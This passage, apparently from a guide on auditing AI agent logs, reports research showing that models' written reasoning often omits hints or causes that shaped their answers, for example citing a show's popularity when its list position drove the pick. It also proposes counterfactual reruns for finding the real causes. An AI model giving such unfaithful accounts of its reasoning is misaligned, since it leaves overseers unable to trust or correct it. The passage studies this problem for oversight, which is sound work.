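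Young also searched for keywords that refer to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Mentioning the hint doesn't necessarily acknowledge that it affected the answer, but the gap suggests that a display should include the reasoning, where available, along with the final answer.

In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

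Written reasoning still affects what models do. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into the reasoning of three models, and the hints reliably changed the answers across 45,000 samples. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a similar effect on actions. Small agents had to work out whether a file was locked before moving it. They were never seen to move the locked file when using their own reasoning. When researchers replaced it with reasoning written for an unlocked file, one agent moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases and another in 41 of 104.

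So the reasoning can influence what the agent does and still leave out other influences. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes testing a single step by replacing its statement with the opposite and seeing whether the conclusion changes. If it doesn't, the step wasn't a reason for the conclusion. A reader of a finished log can't do this, because it requires running the model again.

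### Where a file came from and why

Suppose the database query in step 1 selected only orders since 1 May. The graph shows that the 300 names came from orders.csv and that orders.csv came from this query, so a customer who paid the wrong price only in April can't be on the list. This follows from the recorded commands and files, so the owner can rely on it whatever the agent wrote about its reasons.

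The graph can't show why the agent chose 1 May. The log contains the thought "the fault appeared with the May update", which may be the reason. But the database tool's instructions might include a sample query with that date, which the agent could have copied. The graph would look the same in both cases.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell such cases apart by changing one thing in the instructions, running the model 30 times and checking whether its behaviour changes. In one test, a small model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was at the top of the list, the model picked it in all 30 runs and mentioned in its reasoning that the show was a big hit. When it was at the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs, so the show's position in the list mattered far more than the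 popularity the model cited.

The owner could change the date in the sample query to 1 April and repeat step 1 several times, and should stop each repeat before the emails go out. If the agent then usually asked for orders since 1 April, the sample was causing its choice of date. The repeats would show what tends to influence the agent, which is strong evidence about the original run but not a record of it.

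Asking the agent for its reason would be quicker but less reliable. Karvonen and colleagues gave two models questions with a planted hint, then asked them to explain their answers. When the hint had changed the answer, the larger model's explanations mentioned it 38% of the time on exam questions and never when the hint was the user's own opinion. For the smaller model, the figures were 9% and 1%. The researchers also tried three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of them made another model better at predicting which changes to the instructions would matter than it was with the transcript alone.

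How much this matters depends on what the owner has to decide. The owner can reject the list knowing only that the query left out April, but to stop the agent from making the same mistake next month, they need to know whether to correct its belief about the update or the sample query in its instructions.
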